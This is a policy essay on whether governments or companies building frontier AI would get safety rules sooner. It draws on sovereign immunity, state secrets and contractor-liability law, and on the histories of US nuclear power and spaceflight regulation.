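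The hardware cost of the leading machines doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. If that continued, the largest would have passed $20 billion, roughly the IAPS threshold for a megaproject, around autumn 2026. Epoch AI also lists a rumoured Meta campus that would cost over $200 billion, more than the federal government spends on R&D in a year, but rates it as unlikely.

Cost alone does not explain why the government is behind. Colossus's hardware cost less than 4% of one year's federal R&D commitments, so the government could have afforded a machine like it by giving up other research.

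### China and other countries

Companies build most of the leading models in China too. China produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. Alibaba made 11, behind only OpenAI and Google worldwide. DeepSeek made four, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai made three each. Tsinghua University, a public institution, took part in four.

It is harder to say how far the Chinese government owns or directs this work. Stanford HAI sorts developers by type of organisation and does not record their shareholders or their dealings with officials. A government stake in Alibaba or a government seat on its board would not be enough to make its models state-led under the two-part test. Neither the model counts nor the computing data contain the evidence needed to apply that test. Companies built the Chinese models, but the degree of state direction is unknown, and the index's "industry"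 label does not rule it out.

Governments elsewhere have chosen to share ownership of computing sites openly with firms. Epoch AI classes several large planned sites as public-private, including a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a one-gigawatt campus in France. If these sites go ahead as planned, the purely private share of computing capacity could stop rising.

### The military exception

In most civilian fields, public money has mattered most in early research, and companies have controlled the later stages. Weapons are the main exception. A company cannot develop a nuclear warhead and then look for customers, so the government both decides whether development goes ahead and takes the finished product.

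Bruce and de Figueiredo (2022) calculate in *Innovation in the US Government* that the Department of Defense has received nearly half of federal R&D money over the past 50 years. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) puts defence's share at about 85% around 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and 49% today. The share fell mostly because civilian research grew, especially in medicine.

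The military's share is even higher for R&D that the government does itself. In the 2025 financial year, the Department of Defense did 77% of the $52.9 billion of R&D in facilities the government both owns and runs, according to NCSES. These figures exclude nuclear weapons laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore, which contractors operate.

Even in defence, the government depends heavily on outsiders. Government employees did 28% of all federally funded R&D in 2018, slightly less than companies did. Bruce and de Figueiredo point out that federal research funding has grown substantially over the past few decades while the number of government scientists has not, and they warn that the government may lose the expertise it needs to direct research. Losing that expertise would also make it harder to find inspectors who understand what a company has built.

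AI has followed the civilian pattern, and the military exception has so far made little difference. The government led only 23% of the past AI models in the IAPS data. Its largest known AI supercomputer, Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the computing performance of Colossus in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*.

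## Why the builder's identity could change the rules: incentives and law

Companies build almost all frontier AI today. Whether safety rules would come sooner or work better if governments built it depends on what each kind of builder wants and what the law allows everyone else to do in response. Plausible arguments support opposite predictions.

### The incentives of states

A government can order safety rules for its own project on the first day, whereas officials who want to stop a company usually need a statute, evidence that the company has broken it, and enough time to win an appeal. But the government can withdraw its own orders just as quickly. An official who can halt the project can also tell staff to skip a test because the project is late, and may not have to explain the decision to anyone outside.

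Governments don't have to make a profit, so they lose no sales from a delay. Leung lists three goals for the state. One is to reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, because citizens expect their government to protect them. The other two, economic growth and military leadership, often favour speed.

Rivalry is also harder to manage between states than between firms. If two American AI companies are racing, the US government can make both run the same safety tests, so neither falls behind the other by complying. No authority above the United States and China can do this. The two countries would need a treaty and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it.

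Access to information is perhaps the state's greatest advantage as a builder. A government that owns a project can read its records and question its staff at any time, whereas a regulator often knows only what a company has to report. But the government can also classify what it finds. A secret accident doesn't alarm voters, engineers elsewhere can't learn from it, and the victims may never find out what went wrong.

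### The incentives of firms

A company that expects victims to sue over damage it causes has a reason to take precautions. Once it has paid for those precautions, it also has a reason to want rules that make its competitors pay for them too. Insurers may demand inspections before they will cover a dangerous activity. Even an industry that dislikes regulation may ask for some if an accident at one company would scare customers away from the whole industry.

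These pressures are weakest for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million to remove the risk, even though this would save everyone else far more than that in expected damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A government can pay much more than a company, but often nobody can sue it.

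Competition pushes companies the other way. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Leung quotes, has warned of a race in which "corner-cutting starts happening, and safety gets cut". Companies can also lobby against rules or help write them. Leung quotes a former Monsanto executive, James Enyart, who thought the rules of international commerce "far too important to leave up to government bureaucrats". A company can threaten to move abroad, which a government can't do. The threat is most credible if the company's staff and equipment are easy to move.

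### When the promoter is also the regulator

A body that both promotes and regulates a technology has a conflict of interest even if everyone in it is honest. An agency's budget might depend on finishing a reactor by the end of the year when one of its inspectors finds a fault that would take six months to repair. The inspector reports to a director who also has to answer for the delay, and who knows that the repair will cause one but not whether the fault would cause an accident. Over many such decisions, the agency will probably accept more risk than an outsider would. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which had both jobs, is the best-known example.

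Companies have the same conflict, since their safety staff and product staff answer to the same chief executive. But a government can set up an outside regulator for a company. To police a state-led project, one part of the government has to punish another, and both may answer to a president or prime minister who wants the project finished.

The conflict can also arise when firms lead, because a ministry that subsidises a private industry may be reluctant to regulate it. A separate regulator should therefore help in both cases, but a government that builds the technology has more to lose by creating one.

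### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

The balance of power between states and firms can change as a technology matures, although these arguments treat the builder's incentives as fixed. Leung models that change for general-purpose technologies that also matter to national security. Besides the state, her model includes firms, which want profit, and researchers at universities and non-profits, who want to pursue their research. Each actor's options depend on research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern.

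The model has three phases:

1. **Emergence.** Researchers make the first breakthroughs, mostly with government money, because private investors find the work too uncertain.
2. **Commercialisation.** Companies see a market and start paying for research. The state increasingly needs to buy what they make, and people begin to worry about misuse.
3. **Consolidation.** A few large firms come to dominate. The state clashes with them over the spread of the technology, typically after a well-publicised failure or misuse has created support for regulation.

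In Leung's account, the state loses its lead in funding and innovation just as it becomes more willing to legislate. It can write more specific laws once there are particular products and companies to regulate, but by then the companies know more about the technology than the state does. A long regulatory lag would be normal under this model.

Leung tested the model on American aerospace technology (mainly satellites), biotechnology and cryptography. She predicted how seven relationships would change as each technology matured.

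| Relationship | Predicted change | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The state depends on firms' technology | Stronger | All three |
| The state stops firms from spreading technology abroad | Stronger | All three |
| The public criticises firms for selling to the state | Stronger | Cryptography |
| The state supports researchers | Weaker | All three |
| The state stops researchers from spreading knowledge | Stronger | Biotechnology and cryptography |
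| Firms support researchers | Stronger | All three |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Stronger | Biotechnology |

Leung also made 17 predictions about the actors themselves, for a total of 24 per technology. Her summary tables show that 53 of the 72 results matched her predictions. Aerospace departed from the model ten times, biotechnology six times and cryptography three times. The score is less impressive than it looks because some predictions could hardly fail, such as that firms would keep seeking profit. Leung also refined the model while studying the cases, so they are not an independent test of it.

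She gives three main reasons for the departures. First, aerospace firms depended on government contracts, so the state stayed powerful for longer than the model predicted. Second, companies with little public profile, such as biodefence firms, could work for the state without attracting much criticism. Third, it mattered whether a technology began with military or civilian aims. The state worried about the security of satellites and cryptography from the start, but began to worry about biotechnology only much later.

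The last of these reasons bears directly on whether leadership affects safety rules. Leung suggests that the law might restrict firms and researchers less in fields that began as civilian, because the state would see those fields as less important to defence. She concludes that three cases are not enough to test this. Military origins also differ from state leadership, since firms can develop weapons and governments can run medical projects.

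The new laws in her cases were mostly about security. Worries about China led to tighter export rules for satellites, and the anthrax attacks of 2001 led to restrictions on biological research. With cryptography, the state feared both cyberattacks and losing its ability to read other people's messages. Such laws mainly control who can obtain a technology, and may do little to make its builders careful. The model therefore explains security controls better than rules against accidents. Aerospace also shows that a new technology can inherit rules from an older one, since spacecraft regulation built on existing aircraft regulation. This would make the new technology's regulatory lag misleadingly short.

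### Leung's predictions for AI

In 2019, Leung predicted that the US government would use export controls on AI, that some AI firms would willingly work for it while others met resistance, and that researchers would lose influence. She also expected the law to constrain AI firms more.

The prediction about export controls was right. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and later tightened the restrictions. Leung had warned that controls on software would work poorly, as they had with cryptography, and the government has concentrated on hardware. A rule issued in January 2025 would have extended the controls to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

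The prediction about firms was partly right. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, after more than 4,000 employees objected. Leung expected less visible contractors to take on such work even if a few famous companies refused. Many of the famous companies have since changed their minds. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

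That change supports the prediction about researchers too. Leung noted that Amazon and Microsoft had kept government contracts despite staff protests. In 2024, Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests over its work for the Israeli government. But AI staff can still have great influence when nearly all of them agree. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and it did. This is a loose test of the prediction, because the model defines researchers as people in universities and non-profits, and most of this evidence concerns company employees.

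The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, but the US federal government revoked its main reporting requirements.

### Sovereign immunity

The first obstacle to enforcing rules on a state-led project is *sovereign immunity*, the principle that nobody can sue or fine a government without its consent.

Ohio ran into this obstacle when it sought $250,000 in civil penalties from the US Department of Energy for breaking water-pollution and hazardous-waste laws at its uranium plant in Fernald. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled in April 1992 that Congress had not agreed to let states fine the federal government for past violations of those laws. States could already ask a court to order a federal site to comply in future, but a site that broke the law until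 someone caught it would pay no fine for the delay.

Less than six months later, Congress waived the government's immunity from fines under hazardous waste law through the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992. According to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) document attached to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1992), the EPA had to take enforcement action against federal agencies in the same way as against anyone else, and inspect every federal site that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste. The agencies had to reimburse it for the inspections. FedCenter's *Revisiting the October 1992 FFCA*, an official retrospective, credits the Act with better compliance.

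The Act is still more lenient with the government than with companies. An agency can insist on talking to the head of the EPA before an order against it becomes final. The Act also delayed for three years any fines for storing mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, because the Department of Energy said it needed that long to develop treatments. Under Congress' *Public Law 102-386* (1992), the department remains exempt from those fines as long as it follows an approved treatment plan.

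Fines probably also deter agencies less than companies. A fine reduces a company's profits, but an agency pays with public money and has no shareholders to complain. Punishing individual employees may work better. According to EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities*, federal employees can be criminally liable under the act, although their agencies can't.

The 1992 waiver covers waste, so it would do little to help victims if a government AI project released a dangerous model. They could try suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence much as they would a private person, but without punitive damages. The Act excludes claims about officials' "discretionary" decisions, meaning those that involve policy judgment, and a decision to release a model despite a known risk might well count as one. Congress could explicitly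 waive immunity for AI, as it did for waste.

### The state secrets privilege

Permission to sue the government is of little use if the evidence is secret. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers died. The widows of the dead observers sued under the Tort Claims Act and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force refused but offered to let the surviving crew testify about anything unclassified.

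The trial judge asked to see the documents to decide whether they were secret. When the government refused that too, the judge treated its negligence as proven, and the widows won. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) and set out how the state secrets privilege works. The head of the department must personally consider the material and make a formal claim. The court then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the court should examine the claim. But once the court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies however great that need is.

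The justices accepted the claim even though no one outside the government had read the report. They thought the widows could have made their case by questioning the survivors, since nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the crash. That reasoning also counts against the decision, because a report on an engine fire might have contained little that was secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security* describes a book by Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who argues that the Court could have had the report reviewed in private.

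The widows settled for a total of $170,000. According to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*, the Air Force declassified the crash reports in 1996, and they contained little about the mission. In 2003 the victims' families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, alleging that the Air Force had lied in its sworn statements, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Cornerstone ‘state secrets’ ruling challenged* (2003). The government denied this, and a federal appeals court rejected the families' claim in 2005. Whether or not the Air Force lied, the case shows how hard it is for victims to challenge a secrecy claim while the documents stay secret.

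Only the government can claim or waive this privilege. A company can ask a court to keep its trade secrets from the public, but the judge can usually still read them and let the other side's lawyers see them. Secrecy should therefore protect a state-led project more than a firm-led one. But the government can also claim the privilege in a lawsuit between private parties, so a company that does secret work may benefit too. The privilege applies to evidence in court, so it wouldn't stop a government from giving security clearances to inspectors, who could then enforce rules that the public couldn't check.

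### The government contractor defence

A government that hires a company to build something may pass part of its legal protection on to that company. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a training crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, a design the government's contract had required. If the manufacturer had to pay damages for following the government's instructions, state law would be penalising a choice that the federal government was entitled to make.

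The Court set three conditions for this defence against claims of defective design. The government must have approved precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government about any dangers the supplier knew of. The defence generally does not protect a company that sells the military a standard product, or one whose contract let it decide on the dangerous feature itself.

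In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court emphasised how narrow the defence is. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army's contract made Fluor, the main contractor, responsible for supervising such workers. But Fluor's supervisors were unsure who was supposed to watch Nayeb. He signed out tools he didn't need and used them to make the bomb, and on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. The explosion permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier, who sued Fluor for negligence.

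The justices voted six to three to let the case go ahead, because the Army had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct that Hencely complained about. They added that contractors don't share the government's immunity just because they work for it. The law firm Freshfields notes that the dissenting justices worried such lawsuits could require disclosing classified material and questioning commanders.

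The case also shows how legal responsibility can depend on who made a mistake. The military had interviewed Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. Hencely could sue Fluor for failing to supervise Nayeb, but a suit against the government for approving him would probably have failed, because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat activities in wartime. Direct command also has limits. The Army had written detailed safety rules into its contract and base policies, but Fluor didn't follow them.

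An AI company that sells the government the same model it sells everyone else would have a weak claim to the contractor defence. Its claim would be stronger if it had trained a model to detailed government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. But a developer can't specify everything a model learns in training as precisely as an engineer can specify a hatch, so courts would have to decide whether a harmful behaviour came from the government's instructions or from choices left to the company.

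### Military exclusions in AI laws

Lawmakers can also leave state projects out of safety rules from the start. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a targeting system whether a company or an army's own laboratory builds it. A system that a company sells to both armies and hospitals has to comply, because its purpose isn't exclusively military. A civilian government laboratory isn't exempt merely for being public, but the Act lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine its public bodies, which is much the same problem that Congress dealt with in 1992.

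American state laws have narrower exclusions. California's 2025 law makes large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of those risks. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, exempted work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, unless the system played a substantial part in decisions about jobs or housing. States normally can't regulate the federal government without permission from Congress, so exemptions like Colorado's matter most for contractors. In *Hencely*, the Supreme Court confirmed that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies unless a federal statute prevents it.

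### Predictions to test

The arguments about incentives and law make predictions that the histories of other technologies can support or contradict:

- If direct command matters most, state-led technologies will have shorter regulatory lags than firm-led ones.
- If governments are reluctant to police themselves, state-led technologies will wait longer for a separate regulator, and may get one only after private companies enter the field.
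- If secrecy weakens safety rules, accidents in state programmes will take longer to become public, and reforms will follow the disclosure instead of the accident.
- If immunity matters, public bodies will escape penalties that companies pay for the same violation, and will comply better after they lose their immunity.
- If liability and customer fear are strong enough, some firms or insurers will ask for binding rules after serious accidents.
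- If lobbying and mobility are stronger, rules will be later or weaker where companies are powerful or can easily move.
- If Leung's model is right, major new laws will tend to follow a well-publicised failure or misuse, and many will restrict the spread of the technology.
- If war explains more than leadership does, firms working on weapons in wartime will have rules as late and as secret as those of state projects, and civilian state projects will look more like civilian firms.

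## Nuclear power and satellites: technologies that began in state programmes

Nuclear power is a good first test of these predictions because the United States has had both government weapons plants and company power stations since the 1950s. They rely on the same physics and can release the same hazardous materials, but they have had very different safety regimes.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942, was clearly state-led. Companies and universities did most of the work, but the Army decided what they built and took possession of the bombs. DuPont, a chemical company, built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

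The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), today's civilian regulator, dates the first stable, self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942, in Chicago, and the start-up of Hanford's first reactor to 26 September 1944. The Chicago reactor was an experiment, so the first working use came in 1944, when the Army began relying on Hanford for plutonium.

The Manhattan Project had safety rules from the start, as one would expect if direct command matters most. In 1934 an American committee of radiation experts recommended that nobody receive more than 0.1 roentgen a day (Walker, 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*), and the project's doctors applied that limit to its workers. But the Army could waive its own rules, no outsider could inspect, and people living near the Hanford plant did not know what it made.

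After the war, Congress kept the government's monopoly on nuclear technology but transferred it to a civilian agency. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge and did not allow private commercial reactors.

### One agency with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote the private industry and protect the public from its hazards, while the agency continued to make nuclear weapons.

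The licence requirement for company power stations came about three years before the industry itself. The Act made it illegal to run a private reactor without a licence, and the AEC issued the first one, to Pennsylvania State College, in 1955. The AEC's radiation limits took effect in 1957, the year a commercially licensed reactor first supplied significant power to the grid.

State leadership probably explains much of that speed. The AEC had run reactors for years and knew what to ask about. It also owned all the fuel and lent it to the companies, which gave it leverage that regulators of most industries lack. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that physical assets are far easier to govern than non-physical ones, and few assets are easier to track than a reactor and its uranium. A government that had led the development of a technology that was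 easier to copy might not have kept as much control over it.

Nuclear power had safety rules early on, but they were weaker than this early start suggests. Engineers did not yet know how steel would age in a reactor or how much radiation a large accident would release, so the Atomic Energy Commission judged each application separately. It could permit construction while safety questions were still open, as long as the builder resolved them before loading fuel. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that the industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

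In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The agency refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor, and in August it granted the permit by three votes to one.

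Congress responded in 1957 by making the safety panel's reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. The Fermi 1 reactor partly melted in October 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, but caused no known harm outside the plant.

Those reforms passed as amendments to a law that the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to only $60 million, and a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government insured the rest. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million in government coverage. The combined $560 million was 8% of the $7 billion in damage that an AEC study that year gave as its worst case. Fear of liability led companies to ask Congress for protection from lawsuits rather than for safety rules, which Congress required in return.

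The AEC's conflict of interest did more damage as reactors grew. By the late 1960s its engineers accepted that a melting core might break out of the concrete building around it, which left the emergency cooling system as the main defence. In tests on a nine-inch model core in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had drained the reactor. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only a warning. But the AEC had already moved money from this kind of research to breeder reactors, and it now tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Hearings on the cooling rules eventually took 135 days.

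### The separate regulator

Congress had considered splitting the AEC after the Detroit dispute, but the committee's staff advised against it because there were too few qualified people to staff a purely regulatory agency. Public distrust and the oil embargo of 1973 revived the idea. President Nixon wanted a new agency that would license reactors faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

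The government created a separate regulator thirty years after Hanford started up and twenty years after the law allowed companies into the industry. That order supports the prediction that governments are slow to create an outside regulator until there are private firms to regulate.

At first the NRC did much the same work as the AEC's regulatory staff, but officials responsible for developing reactors could no longer overrule it. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the signs. The NRC imposed new requirements on training, staffing and control rooms, and stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant. In 1987 it shut the two working reactors at Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, indefinitely because of operator misconduct, including sleeping on duty.

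### The weapons plants

None of this applied to the plants that made material for bombs. They passed from the AEC to the agency that became the Department of Energy in 1977, and they remained self-regulated.

| Measure | Company power reactors | Government weapons plants |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | 1957 | 1944 |
| First binding rule | 1954 | 1993, if internal orders do not count |
| Separate regulator | 1975 | None |
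| Whom the rule binds | Every operator | Contractors |
| Who inspects | NRC staff based at each plant | The department, with a board that can only advise |
| What penalty follows | A fine, a shutdown or a lost licence | Since 1996, a fine on the contractor |
| Who can see the facts | The public, apart from security and trade secrets | Mostly the department |

Contracts had long required the firms running the Department of Energy's nuclear plants to follow its safety orders, but breaking an order carried no fine. In 1988 Congress allowed fines, and the department decided that it first had to reissue its orders as formal rules, which explains the 1993 date. *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that after eleven years the department had done so for only two of eleven safety areas, and that the contracts had not been enough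 to fix safety problems. By then the fines totalled $1.8 million, but non-profit contractors did not have to pay a third of that because they were exempt. Congress ended the exemption in 2005, according to GAO.

GAO reported that secrecy helped keep contractors at the nuclear weapons plants out of reach of most environmental laws until the 1980s. In December 1949, staff at Hanford deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and people downwind did not find out until 1986. The Three Mile Island accident released 14 or 15 curies of the same isotope, by an estimate that Walker cites, and the radio reported the accident that morning. The NRC began rewriting its rules within months. The weapons plants had no comparable reform until press reports and official reviews exposed their contamination in the mid-1980s, although the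 accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also helped persuade Congress to allow fines.

At Rocky Flats, near Denver, the contractor Rockwell mixed low-level radioactive waste with cement so badly that thousands of blocks crumbled and cracked. GAO blamed this partly on poor planning and oversight by the Department of Energy. The FBI raided the plant in 1989, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The department, which owned the plant and supervised the work, paid no fine.

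The Department of Energy nearly gave up regulating itself. Its secretary promised outside regulation of worker safety in 1993, and in 1995 its advisory committee concluded that "self-regulation has failed". But Rezendes (1998), in *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, told Congress that the department had retreated to a two-year trial in which the NRC would simulate regulation at a few sites. The first four included no reactors or weapons plants. Managers at one of them, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had volunteered because they were confident of passing. By 2002 the department called its position on outside regulation "neutral", according to GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002).

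The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998), which Congress had created ten years earlier to advise the department, raised serious objections to the change. It concluded that outside regulation would harm national security, raise costs and do little for public trust. The board had a stake in the outcome, since a full regulator might have replaced it, but the NRC's estimate that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff supported the board's concern about costs.

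Besides who owns them, weapons plants differ from power stations because weapons work is secret in every country that does it, and the Cold War made output urgent. The Tennessee Valley Authority helps separate the effect of ownership from these other influences, because it is a federal corporation that generates civilian electricity. It needs NRC licences like any company, and it had to answer to the NRC, then newly created, after a technician with a candle started a seven-hour fire at its Browns Ferry plant in March 1975. Government ownership by itself therefore did not prevent outside regulation. The government plants that escaped it were also secret and had a military purpose.

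### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactors are secret and largely self-regulated, yet the Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955 under a programme that Admiral Hyman Rickover led until 1982.

Rickover's office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, including crew training, so it could not blame another department for a fault. Because he held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, neither could easily overrule him. A 1982 executive order gave his successors eight-year terms, so they would stay in office longer than most people who might want a ship finished early. The Navy also has its own reasons to prevent a leak, because crews live close to the reactors and it would lose access to many ports. The programme doesn't need a licence, but it sends new designs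 to the civilian regulator for review.

These habits seem to matter more for safety than whether a government or navy runs the reactor. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho surged out of control and killed three technicians. Six months later a reactor on the Soviet submarine *K-19* lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks. The US Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, with everyone aboard, although investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

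Outsiders have to take much of this record on trust. Still, Congress's auditors visited the programme's shore sites in 1991 and found no significant problems, and a reactor accident in a foreign harbour would be hard to hide. The Navy's record is good evidence that a state operator can police itself well, but weaker evidence that other state projects will, because the programme depended on unusual independence and on one man who ran it for over thirty years.

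### Faster reactor approvals since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders on nuclear power. One told the Department of Energy to authorise privately built test reactors itself, with the aim of having three of them running a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department can do this because the 1954 Act exempts reactors built under contract for the government's own account from civilian licensing.

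The Department of Energy chose 11 projects in August 2025. Reactors by Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy went critical in June 2026, and a fourth, by Aalo Atomics, did so on 4 July itself (Department of Energy, 2026). Aalo had broken ground only eight months earlier. Its reactor ran at zero power, meaning it produced almost no heat, so the test was much less dangerous than normal operation. Oklo's test reactor in Texas went further, and the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, according to *US test reactor cleared for operations* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

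These are firm-led projects, but their regulator has the AEC's old conflict of interest. The department picked the companies, had a presidential deadline to meet, decided whether the reactors were safe enough to start, and then issued a press release celebrating a "win" for nuclear energy. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had also cut hundreds of pages from its safety and security orders and shown the new versions to the companies but not to the public. The quick results are strong evidence about speed but little evidence about safety, since serious accidents would be rare in the first year even under poor rules.

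Companies that want to sell electricity from these designs still need NRC approval. A rule the agency finalised on 22 October 2026 lets them support their applications with data from tests under the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The NRC is itself under pressure, since another of the May orders told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and the president dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the agency, finds real gains in efficiency but warns that further changes could undermine its independence and public confidence.

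Outside scrutiny of the weapons sites has weakened too. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only advise, so it depends on the cooperation of the Department of Energy (DOE), which it is supposed to check. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the government's nuclear site in Nevada, reports that the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. According to a campaign appeal in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), the board has only one of its five members left, too few to issue a formal recommendation.

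### Space treaties and launch licences

Spaceflight also began as a state monopoly, but its first binding rules came from a treaty. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. It did little more than transmit a radio signal, so the first practical use is better dated to April 1960, when the American satellite TIROS-1 began sending back cloud pictures that forecasters could use. Companies soon built their own satellites. AT&T paid for Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962, but had to buy the launch from NASA, the US space agency.

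The Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967, was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies to operate there. The treaty permits private activity, but each state must authorise and supervise its own companies and is responsible for what they do. A state is also liable for damage caused by objects it launches. The regulatory lag was seven years, which is short for an international agreement, and the treaty bound governments before there was a private launch industry to lobby against it.

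The treaty is hard to enforce because only another state can make a claim and no court can compel payment. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about C$6 million towards the clean-up. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, without admitting liability.

The United States began regulating private launches soon after they started. A Texas company, Space Services, sent the first privately funded rocket into space in September 1982, after applying to several agencies that had no procedure for approving it. Two years later, the Commercial Space Launch Act required a licence for private launches and put the Department of Transportation in charge. The Outer Space Treaty probably hastened the Act, since the government would have been liable if a private rocket had hit another country. The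 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over licensing in 1995.

The Act also required the regulator to promote the industry, a combination of duties that had caused much trouble at the AEC. Even so, by 2024 no launch licensed by the FAA had killed or seriously injured a member of the public. The FAA's fines are small. In September 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX for breaking licence conditions on two launches in 2023, less than 1% of the list price of one Falcon 9 launch.

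### The people on board

The launch rules protect people on the ground much better than people in the rocket. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from writing general rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, reasoning that a young industry needed time to learn. Companies must tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. The FAA can restrict a particular design or practice only after it has caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss.

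Congress meant the bar to last eight years but has extended it repeatedly. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California, killing one of its two test pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, reported within nine months that FAA staff had felt pressure to approve test permits quickly. In November 2015 Congress extended the bar to 2023. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 extended it again, to 1 January 2028. Contrary to what Leung's model would suggest, this publicised failure did not bring a new safety law, and a growing industry got the delay it had asked for.

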